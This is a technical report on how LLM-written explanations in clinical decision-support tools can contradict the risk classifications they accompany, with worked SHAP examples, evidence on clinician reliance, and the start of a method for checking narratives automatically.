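# Contradictions between AI-written explanations and the classifications they explain: how they arise and how to detect them

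## Computed classifications, narrative explanations and contradictions between them

Clinical decision-support software applies a decision procedure to patient data and returns a result that a clinician can act on, such as a risk class, a severity score or an imaging category. This report calls that result the *computed classification*. Developers increasingly pair it with a *narrative*, a few sentences of explanation from a large language model. In many systems separate steps produce the two, and nothing ensures that they agree. A *contradiction* occurs when the narrative and the computed output (the classification or the recorded reasons for it) cannot both be right.

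The following case is invented. A hospital tool estimates the probability that a patient on a general ward will deteriorate. For one patient it computes 0.34. The hospital's cut-off is 0.20, so the screen shows "high risk". Underneath, a language model has written: "This young patient is stable, with a mildly raised lactate. Routine observation is appropriate." (Lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissues get too little oxygen.)

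A nurse who read only those two sentences would conclude that the patient is at low risk. That conclusion is the *narrated verdict*, the class a reader would infer from the narrative alone. It contradicts the class above the narrative, even though the words "low risk" appear nowhere in the text and every fact in it may be correct.

### Cut-offs and SHAP values

The deterioration tool's classifier outputs only a number between 0 and 1. A separate rule classes the patient as high risk if the number is 0.20 or more. If the hospital raised the cut-off to 0.40, the patient who scored 0.34 would no longer be classed as high risk. A low cut-off catches more of the patients who go on to deteriorate but also causes more false alarms. Hospitals often accept this because a missed deterioration is worse than an unnecessary review.

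This makes "high risk" easy to misread as "likely to deteriorate". The class means only that the risk is high enough to act on. If the tool's probabilities match what happens on the wards, about 34 of every 100 patients with this score will deteriorate. A language model that receives the 0.34 without the cut-off cannot work out the class.

Many tools also record why the number came out as it did. A *feature attribution* is a number for each input showing how far that input pushed the prediction up or down. The most used method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from the average prediction over a reference group of patients and divides the gap between that average and this patient's prediction among the inputs. In the invented case:

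| Input | Attribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | | 0.08 |
| Lactate | +0.16 | 0.24 |
| Respiratory rate | +0.11 | 0.35 |
| Creatinine (a marker of kidney function) | +0.03 | 0.38 |
| Age | −0.04 | 0.34 |

The column of attributions always adds up to the model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It is useful for checking, because a column that doesn't add up contains an error.

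The individual numbers are harder to calculate because an input's effect usually depends on which other inputs the calculation already includes. SHAP averages that effect over every order in which the inputs could enter. Suppose that creatinine and age have the same effect whatever the other values are, while lactate and respiratory rate reinforce each other. Starting from 0.08, lactate alone raises the expected prediction to 0.20, respiratory rate alone raises it to 0.15, and the two together raise it to 0.35. Lactate adds 0.12 if it enters before respiratory rate and 0.20 if it enters after, an average of 0.16. Respiratory rate adds 0.07 if it enters before lactate and 0.15 if it enters after, an average of 0.11.

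An attribution therefore does not measure how much the prediction would change if the value were missing. In this example, subtracting lactate's attribution of +0.16 from the prediction of 0.34 gives 0.18, but the expected prediction without the lactate result would be 0.15 + 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.14. A narrative with the sentence "without the lactate the risk would be 18%" would be wrong, although the arithmetic looks sound.

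Units cause a similar problem. The attributions above are in probability, but software often computes them on the logit (log-odds) scale. The running total would then start from the average logit and end at about −0.66, the logit of 0.34. A language model that read these attributions as percentage points would misstate all of them.

SHAP values also depend on choices that users rarely see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the method needs a reference group and a rule for what it means for an input to be absent. One rule replaces the absent input with values from the reference group, while another uses values that usually accompany the inputs that are present. The two rules agree in general only when the inputs are independent of one another, and lactate and respiratory rate in sick patients are not. Other attribution methods differ further. The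 paper cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The attributions on file therefore record what one method computed under one set of assumptions. A checker (any procedure that compares a narrative with the computed output and flags contradictions) can detect when a narrative contradicts that record, but the record is not a definitive account of why the model produced 0.34.

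### Three kinds of system

Which output counts as the computed classification depends on how the software is built.

In the deterioration tool, a language model explains the output of a separate classifier. A real example is the system in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, which predicts whether patients will return to the emergency department. Its prompt gives the language model the SHAP values in order of size, the probability cut-offs between low and high risk, and statistics on the whole cohort for comparison. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) used a simpler prompt with the predicted probability and a table of the four most important inputs, and asked for a story of about ten sentences. Developers add the language model because, as *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) argues,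 clinicians use a physiological account to verify a result and pass it on, and a ranked list of variables does not provide one, even if it is mathematically faithful. In this design, the computed classification is the class that the classifier outputs. The probability, the cut-off and the attributions are the recorded reasons for it, and the narrative cannot change any of them.

Other systems use one model both to classify and to explain. *CLSGen* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to give a class probability together with a written explanation. One of its tasks is predicting death outside hospital within a set number of days. The computed classification is the label or probability that the software stores and displays, and the narrative is the explanatory text around it. These are separate outputs, so they can contradict each other even when one model produces both. Usually no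 reasons are recorded to compare the narrative with, so only the verdict it states can be checked directly.

A language model can also work out a clinical score in prose. CURB-65, a severity score for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, a respiratory rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Three points or more mean high severity. Suppose the model correctly lists confusion, a respiratory rate of 32 and an age of 71, but concludes "CURB-65 score 2, moderate severity". Those findings add up to 3. The computed classification is the final score and category, since that is what goes into the patient's notes, and the narrative is the working before it. There is no separate calculation to check the score against unless someone adds one. If the software computes the score with a calculator and the language model only describes the result, the system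 is the same type as the deterioration tool.

### Errors that are not contradictions

A wrong classification is an error about the patient, whereas a contradiction is a mismatch between two outputs of the same system. Suppose a laboratory mix-up produced the high lactate result and the patient is well. A narrative that accurately explained the high-risk class would then agree with a wrong classification. The reassuring narrative would be right about the patient by chance but would still contradict the class, and the nurse could not tell which to believe.

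The two problems can occur together. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compared the wording of explanations with the evidence that a simple, transparent classifier found in the same input. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned considerably more evidence for competing labels than explanations of correct ones did. An explanation that cites much evidence against its own label may therefore be a reason to recheck the label. The study examined cues in text, though, and does not establish how strong the signal would be for a ward patient's blood results.

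An explanation can also agree with the class but give the wrong reasons for it. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing it is to its reader. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), clinical language models cited many concepts that had little to do with their answers. Only 19.2% of the 156 symptoms they cited drove the answer. The share was highest for anatomical concepts, at 31.8%. In one case, a model cited cardiac anomalies and DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder), which drove its answer, and maternal substance use, which did not. A reader of that explanation would reach the same verdict as the model and notice nothing wrong.

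A false reason is also a contradiction only if it conflicts with something the system recorded. For example, a narrative that reverses the effect of an input contradicts the SHAP table, if there is one. Without a table, only experiments on the model can expose the false reason.

A more plausible explanation can even be less likely to agree with the record. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a population in which age raises the risk of kidney disease, and trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. Because both age and kidney disease make admission more likely, the link between them was reversed among hospital patients, and the SHAP values showed higher age lowering the predicted risk. The model was well calibrated for those patients. A language model asked to explain one of its predictions might easily write that the patient's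 advanced age increases the risk. A doctor would find that sentence plausible, and it would be true of the simulated population as a whole, but it would contradict the recorded attribution.

A narrative can also invent a fact without contradicting the classification. If the narrative in the deterioration case had explained the high-risk class correctly but added a history of heart failure that the patient does not have, it would conflict with the chart but not with anything the classifier computed. Finding such errors can be just as important, but it is a different task that requires checking the text against the patient's record. A narrative does contradict the classification when it misstates an input, for example by giving the respiratory rate as 16 when the classifier received 28. General medical claims are not contradictions in this sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call them assumptions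 and judge them by whether they are reasonable, since no table of attributions can confirm or refute them.

### What can contradict, and how much it matters

Six parts of a narrative can conflict with the computed output. The grades below are based on what a clinician would probably do after reading the sentence, not on patient outcome data.

| What conflicts | A sentence that would conflict in the deterioration case | Grade |
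|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "This patient is at low risk." | Severe |
| Recommended action | "Routine observation is appropriate." | Severe |
| Stated value | "The predicted risk is 14%." | Severe if the value crosses a cut-off, otherwise moderate |
| Direction of a factor | "The respiratory rate lowers the risk." | Moderate |
| Degree of certainty | "Deterioration is almost certain." | Moderate |
| Order of factors | "Creatinine is the main reason for the score." | Minor |

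Verdict and action come first because they determine whether anyone comes to the bedside. In both, the direction of the error also matters, because false reassurance can delay treatment, while a false alarm usually leads to a review and some loss of staff trust in the tool. A reversed factor is less dangerous if the verdict is stated correctly, but it can send a clinician looking in the wrong place. The order of the factors comes last, partly because it is fragile. Lactate and respiratory rate are only 0.05 apart, and a different reference group could swap them.

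In the two sentences from the case, "young" agrees with the record, since age lowered the prediction by 0.04. "Stable" conflicts with the high-risk class. It is also hard to reconcile with the respiratory rate, the second-largest contribution, which the narrative omits. An omission is not a contradiction by itself, because a short text can be correct but incomplete. Here, though, readers can accept "stable" because the narrative leaves out the respiratory rate.

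"A mildly raised lactate" gets the direction right. The word "mildly" has to be checked against the laboratory value rather than the attribution, because a lactate only a little above normal can still account for the largest share of a prediction. "Routine observation is appropriate" contradicts the computed output if the hospital's protocol requires more than routine observation for high-risk patients, as such protocols generally do. If there is no protocol, the sentence still counts toward the narrated verdict.

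The narrative contains two severe contradictions, one in the verdict and one in the action. A checker that compared only the direction of each factor would miss both, because the narrative gives the correct direction for the two factors it mentions. How often each kind of contradiction occurs depends on the design, and measured rates mean little unless the checking method is also known.

### Hedged wording

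Suppose the narrative had read "deterioration is possible but unlikely". This may or may not contradict a probability of 0.34, depending on what "unlikely" means, and clinicians do not agree on its meaning.

da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, gave 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a Brazilian cancer centre ten terms from radiology reports. Each participant placed the terms on a scale from 1, most against a diagnosis, to 10, most in favour. Radiologists put "unlikely" anywhere from 1 to 8, and referring physicians anywhere from 1 to 9. The group averages were close, at 2.66 and 2.85, so the profession as a whole has a fairly stable sense of the word. That is little help to a patient whose radiologist and surgeon stand at opposite ends of the range.

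Asking for percentages produces a similar spread. Ott (2021), in *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, surveyed 131 American physicians about 27 probability words. The most common figure for "unlikely" was 10%, but 77% of respondents gave a different one. "Possible" averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. The survey gave no clinical context, which some respondents objected to, so the figures may overstate the confusion in clinical practice.

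Wording alone can also change a patient's category. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, the original scan reports left 15.5% of cases indeterminate. When reviewers reassessed the reports by their language alone, using fixed thresholds of certainty, the share fell to 12.0%.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to assign numbers to eleven expressions of probability and compared the answers with pooled results from human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but tended to assign them higher probabilities, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "certain". For "possible", the models averaged about 51, against about 37 for people. When such a model writes "unlikely", a reader will tend to assume a lower probability than the model assigns to the word.

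Choosing a word to express likelihood or uncertainty is a separate skill from interpreting one. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) simulated the output of an upstream prediction model and had nine language models pick one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the prediction was. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, where a high score means that stronger words consistently went with higher probabilities. On uncertainty it scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. A different statistical measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, so part of the shortfall came from the measure used. Stating the summary figures in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the models have trouble turning the numbers into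 words. A narrative about a risk score is therefore more likely to misstate the degree of certainty than the likelihood, at least when a strong model writes it.

Words for probability also need to be kept separate from words for class. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33%. On that scale, a patient with a score of 0.25 is unlikely to deteriorate, but the score is above the hospital's cut-off, so the patient is classified as high risk. A narrative that included only "unlikely to deteriorate" would be accurate but would lead most readers to infer the wrong class.

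A checker that has only the labels "agrees" and "contradicts" must assign one of them even when a narrative's verdict is unclear. It works better with a third label for unclear verdicts and a range of probabilities for each phrase instead of a single figure. MIT News reported that researchers at MIT represented each phrase used by radiologists as a probability distribution. The writer of the narrative can more simply print the probability and the cut-off next to the word.

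### Cohen's kappa

Judging narratives means comparing labels from two sources, for instance a checker and a clinician, or two clinicians. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor measure when one label is rare. *Cohen's kappa* corrects it for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In an invented example, a clinician and a checker each label the same 100 narratives:

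| | Checker: contradiction | Checker: no contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: contradiction | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Clinician: no contradiction | 6 | 82 | 88 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 narratives, so pₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement is about 0.77, the sum of 0.12 × 0.14 for "contradiction" and 0.88 × 0.86 for "no contradiction". Kappa is therefore about 0.56, which is much less impressive than 90% agreement. A checker that never flagged anything would agree with this clinician on 88 narratives but have a kappa of 0.

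Published kappas vary widely with the task. In *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxic-content detection, a language model judged whether each explanation supported the label beside it, contradicted it or did neither. One author independently labelled 150 of the same samples, and agreement with the model reached a kappa of 0.92. Da Silva and colleagues reported kappas between 0.10 and 0.35 for the ranking of certainty words in the Brazilian study. Those values may be low partly because basic kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as disagreeing just as much as a 2 and a 9. For ordered scales, a weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

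## How clinicians use written explanations

The nurse in the invented case sees "high risk" above a narrative that describes the patient as stable and recommends routine observation. If the nurse acts on the classification, someone reviews the patient and the contradiction does little harm, but acting on the narrative leaves a patient with a 34% chance of deteriorating waiting for review. The contradiction may also do some good if the nurse notices it and goes to the bedside to resolve it.

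No published experiment appears to have measured how often each of these happens. Researchers could do so with a simple design in which they show two groups of clinicians the same class, give one group a narrative that supports it and the other a narrative that implies a different class, and compare their decisions. The existing evidence is indirect because it comes from related situations, mostly ones in which the text supports the displayed answer and the answer is wrong.

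### The closest clinical evidence

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers gave clinicians deliberately faulty reasons without telling them. A model recommended an insulin dose and listed how much each input had contributed. For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the inputs. Clinicians chose a dose on their own, then after seeing the model's dose, and then after seeing the faulty reasons as well. This design can show whether bad reasons draw clinicians away from a dose or make them less confident in it, but not which of two verdicts they prefer, because a shuffled list does not recommend a different dose.

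Doctors in an earlier study came across real contradictions. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo patients' complaints from Russian health records, each with a diagnosis, and asked it to explain why they matched. Three experienced doctors checked the explanations. One of the authors, who had medical training, then reviewed 40 explanations that at least two of the doctors had marked as wrong, and found that 11 contradicted the diagnosis. The doctors' comments had mentioned the contradiction in only 6.

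The doctors assessed an explanation only if they had already accepted the diagnosis, so in each of those 11 cases at least two doctors had accepted the diagnosis despite the contradictory text. That is mildly reassuring, but the procedure would miss any case where a contradictory text persuaded a doctor to reject a diagnosis, because that doctor would have skipped the questions about the text. The doctors also had the explicit task of looking for errors, unlike a nurse reading an alert.

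In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. In one scenario, two attribution methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert. The top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the factors from the other did. The clinicians were largely unconcerned, as long as the alert was accurate. A senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong with the patient.

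This is the best evidence that clinicians would put the class first, but it has two weaknesses. First, both sets of reasons supported the alert, so nobody had to choose between "high risk" and "stable". Second, the researchers selected alerts they knew were correct, while a nurse on a ward only learns later whether an alert was correct. One senior doctor in the same interviews said that a factor that came "out of context" was enough to make them less certain. A narrative that calls a high-risk patient stable would presumably make a doctor at least as uncertain.

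### Text that supports a wrong answer

Most experiments on explanations exclude contradictions by design. The text supports the answer on the screen, and the researchers vary whether that answer is right. They measure how much the text adds to the answer's influence. These experiments are still relevant to contradictions, because text that can make a wrong answer more persuasive might also make a right one less so.

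The early results were mixed. In the study by Umerenkov and colleagues, each doctor judged the same diagnoses with and without an explanation. One doctor accepted 48 diagnoses only with the explanation and 7 only without it. The other two showed the same pattern, with counts of 38 and 11 for one and 39 and 17 for the other. All three saw the explained versions first, so the order could account for some of the difference. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, from the same year, reported that adding an explanation to the AI's suggestion did not significantly increase adherence. Its explanations were basic lists of important variables, some of which participants found physiologically implausible.

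Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared written explanations with heat maps by having 85 doctors and medical students read 80 chest X-rays each. An AI suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Its suggestion came alone, with a heat map of the image, with a written explanation, or with both. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written explanation than with the heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Participants were misled most when a wrong suggestion came with a written explanation whose clinical content was mostly true. They were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

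The participants rated text the most useful format, even though it misled them most. They also believed that the heat-map system was less accurate than the text system, although the two were equally accurate. Clinicians' preferences would therefore have been a poor guide for a developer choosing a format.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The average gain, weighted by those frequencies, was about 3 points. These figures suggest that explanations are worth having if the AI is right often enough. However, the calculation applies only if the explanation supports the AI's answer. An explanation that contradicts a correct classification would fail in the cases where the students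 benefited.

The largest comparison of this kind is a study of skin diagnosis that Nature Medicine published on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department. The study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In the first, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma. The AI was right on ten of the photographs and wrong on two. In the second, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs and typed the most likely skin diseases in their own words. Each participant saw the AI's prediction in one of four forms: with only a confidence figure, with a heat map, with similar images, or with an explanation written by GPT-4V.

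For the laypeople, text had the largest effect in both directions:

| Change in laypeople's accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with text |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

The texts described ambiguous features as if they met the criteria for the predicted disease, for instance by calling a harmless but irregular mole asymmetrical. They seldom included invented details. A wrong prediction without an explanation lowered the laypeople's scores by 14.6 points, and adding the text lowered them by another 6.5. The displayed answer therefore had more influence than the explanation. If that also held when the two disagreed, most people would follow the displayed class. It may not hold, because a narrative that implies a different class gives the reader a second answer as well as a set of reasons.

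*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside medicine, separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. It used forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity consumption, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers. These simulated readers estimated the size of each forecast's error and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some saw the narrative explanation for that forecast, and others saw one for a different week.

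Neither narrative improved accuracy, which stayed between 45% and 48%. Average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever it contains. The differences are small, though, and the increase for the wrong narrative was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Narratives had a clearer effect when the researchers corrupted the input data so that the forecasts became unreliable. The readers detected this in 30% of cases without a narrative and in 15% with one. The narratives had described the corrupted data as though nothing were wrong. It is unknown whether a nurse would react as these models did.

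### Wrong reasons for a right answer

The best evidence on how specialists respond to false reasons for a correct answer comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

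The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, 7.2 points more than the short-answer group and 9.7 points more than the list group. Part of this advantage may come from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it explained step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer. The advantage disappeared on the cases where the output was equally right or equally wrong in every format. On those cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step text, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI. In a separate analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage.

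Spitzer and colleagues also recorded how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's (for the list, its first entry):

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

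With step-by-step text, a wrong explanation did not stop radiologists from giving the right diagnosis. With the other two formats, they matched a correct GPT-4 diagnosis 9 to 13 percentage points less often when the explanation was wrong. The false reasons may have caused this drop, or the cases that GPT-4 explained badly may have been harder. Each comparison includes few cases. For instance, GPT-4's step-by-step output was wrong in only 4 of the 20. A match also does not prove that GPT-4 influenced the radiologist, who may have reached the same diagnosis independently.

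The table does not fully support Spitzer and colleagues' argument that step-by-step text helped because visible reasoning lets physicians detect errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists went along with the step-by-step text 30.4% of the time and with the short answer 30.6% of the time. They accepted wrong answers less often with the step-by-step text only in comparison with the list of five, whose first entry they accepted in 80% of such cases.

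Other experiments suggest that people judge an explanation largely by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a non-clinical study, found that users' trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed were also less likely to find the errors. In the deterioration case, a nurse who already thinks the patient looks well would be the least likely to question the word "stable".

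In *Explanations Considered Harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave people correct advice with misleading explanations. Some were so influenced by the explanation that they never checked whether the advice was right, which the researchers call a "halo effect" of explainable AI. This is the most worrying result for contradictions, because the explanations led people to the wrong decision even though the advice was correct.

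Noticing an inconsistency can protect readers from relying on a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared wrong answers that came with no explanation, a consistent explanation, or an explanation containing an inconsistency. The users, who were not clinicians, relied on the wrong answers most when the explanation was consistent. Inconsistencies served as a sign that the answer was unreliable. A contradictory narrative might therefore be safer than a coherent one when the class is wrong, but it also gives readers a reason to doubt a correct class.

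### Evidence that clinicians resist

The physicians in the skin study did much better than the laypeople. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any of the four formats. Overall, text helped them least, raising accuracy by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the published version. Text also brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians use an explanation to test a hypothesis they already hold, while laypeople use it to form one.

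This resilience may be weaker than it looks, because the physicians put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so a wrong prediction could not have lowered their accuracy by much. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more persuasive. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they gave a correct answer only when the AI did. Experience with skin disease also reduced deference. But a participant who could not diagnose the images at all would count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects lack of skill.

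With written explanations, the proportion of physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, a larger increase than with any other format. Their final accuracy was about the same in either order. A deterioration alert usually reaches staff before they have reassessed the patient, which is the order in which physicians were more deferential.

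The strongest evidence that doctors can improve on bad advice comes from intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult sepsis cases. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose optimally 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the recommendation would have been optimal 31.8% of the time. Physicians without AI chose optimally 47.1% of the time, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it often chose a treatment one step away, and these choices were optimal far more often than choices further away.

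The recommendation still influenced the physicians. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor. The physicians could also compare the recommended treatment with the patient's data, and the experiment did not test a written narrative.

Good explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when they saw only the AI's prediction and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

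*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should not ask models to give users reasons for their outputs. According to the paper, people learn how far to trust a washing machine's estimated finishing time by seeing how often it is right. They have no such record for a chatbot's fluent text, and because it resembles human reasoning, they treat it as coming from someone who knows more than they do. The deterioration tool produces both kinds of output. Staff can learn over months how often the patients it rates high-risk deteriorate, but they get almost no feedback on whether its narratives were accurate.

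The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues did not test it, and the gains among radiologists and dermatologists count against a general ban. The disagreement depends on whether readers know enough about the case independently to check the text. The radiologists had the scans and an average of 13.6 years of experience, while many readers of a ward alert have less information about the case and less experience.

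### Which readers are most exposed

*A reader who sees only the text*, such as a doctor who receives it in a phone message or a patient who reads it in an online portal, cannot compare it with the predicted class. Such a reader will act on the verdict in the text or on their own knowledge of the case. Patients are in the weakest position, since laypeople in the skin study lost the most accuracy when the text supported a wrong answer. An experienced doctor away from the bedside may not be much safer, because the physicians in that study could see the photograph, while a doctor reading a phone message may have only the two sentences.

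A clinician who sees both the classification and the explanation under time pressure could catch a contradiction but may not look for it. Eye-tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that when a scheduling tool added explanations, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide on. They accepted no more of the advice than before, and the researchers concluded that users had read the explanation instead of checking the plan. Scheduling differs from diagnosis, but an explanation shown under a risk class could distract clinicians from the vital signs in the same way.

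Printing the attributions beside the narrative may not help clinicians much. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, radiologists often consulted the heat map but seldom the numerical attributions. Clinicians could miss a sentence that reversed the effect of the respiratory rate, even with the correct number beside it. When the same radiologists consulted a wrong suggestion, they were wrong 72% of the time, which is further evidence that a displayed answer strongly influences decisions by itself.

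That influence would favour the class if the narrative contained only reasons, but clinicians also want to know what to do. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for time-critical emergencies, one participant responded to a medium-risk label by asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" A narrative stating that "routine observation is appropriate" answers that question, which the label "high risk" does not. A hurried nurse could accept the "high risk" label, follow the narrative's advice and not notice that the two conflict.

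The sepsis experiment gives some idea of how physicians respond to conflicting advice on a screen. One group saw two or three treatments to consider. One participant wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The conflict did not prompt these physicians to set the advice aside and think the case through afresh. They chose one of the listed plans in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without AI, and were about as likely to do so when the list was poor. Their choices were optimal 47.9% of the time, almost the same as without AI.

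None of these studies reproduced the pressure of working on a ward. The sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. Kayser and colleagues made participants rest for three minutes between blocks and offered them a guided meditation. Their participants spent 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with a written explanation and 36.0 seconds on one without. A nurse with several alerts to answer may read only the classification or only the explanation, and nobody has established which.

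A reader who copies an explanation into the patient's record can mislead colleagues who don't see the classification. Suppose that a nurse pastes "This young patient is stable" into the notes at the end of a shift, without the class or the probability. To a doctor who opens the notes that night, the sentence appears to be a colleague's assessment, with no sign that a language model wrote it. Even a doctor who is sceptical of AI advice may therefore accept it.

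There seems to be no experiment on copied narratives, but clinicians have described why written output carries weight. A junior doctor interviewed by Rahman and colleagues expected staff to use such tools as "bargaining chips" in disputes, because colleagues trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI recommendation once it was in the health record. A contradictory narrative makes that worry unavoidable, because if both "high risk" and "routine observation is appropriate" are on file, anything the nurse does will go against one of them.

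## Checking a narrative written about another model's output

In the deterioration tool, the classifier produces the class, the probability and the attributions before the language model starts writing. This kind of system is the easiest to check because those saved outputs contain the correct answers to most questions about the narrative. The remaining task is to turn a few sentences of free text into claims that software can compare with the saved outputs.

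Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues described a method for checking such narratives in December 2024, and later studies have built on it. A second language model reads the finished narrative and fills in a short form listing the factors the text mentions, their order of importance, the direction in which each one pushes the prediction, and their values. Ordinary code then compares the form with the record and counts the matches.

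### Saving the record

The software has to save the record when it makes the prediction. Recalculating the attributions a month later, with a retrained classifier or a different reference group, could produce numbers that the language model never received.

The system for detecting abnormal heart rhythms in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* offers a usable template. For each heartbeat, it gives the language model the predicted label and its confidence, the average prediction that SHAP starts from, and the most important inputs, each with its name, measured value, SHAP value and direction. The deterioration tool's record would also need the cut-off, the scale of the attributions (probability or logit) and the action the hospital's protocol requires for each class.

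The record should also show which inputs were missing. In the data behind *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, 81.5% of the test cases had no usable lactate result and 84.7% had no usable mean arterial pressure. If a narrative described the lactate as normal in one of those cases, the claim would be unsupported, and a checker could detect this only if the record showed that the value was missing.

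*Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* had a similar problem with data on exercise, which was unclear or undocumented for about 60% of visits. The researchers split it into two inputs: whether staff had documented the patient's exercise, and what they had written. If the first input raised a patient's predicted risk, the sentence "lack of exercise raises the risk" would be false, even though it sounds like a fair summary of an input with "exercise" in its name. A checker needs each input's full definition to catch this error.

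### Extracting the claims

The extractor receives the narrative, a description of the prediction task and a list of every input the classifier uses. It does not receive the attributions, since a model that could see the right answer might read it into the text. For each factor it finds, it returns three items:

- the *rank*, meaning the factor's place in the order of importance that the narrative implies
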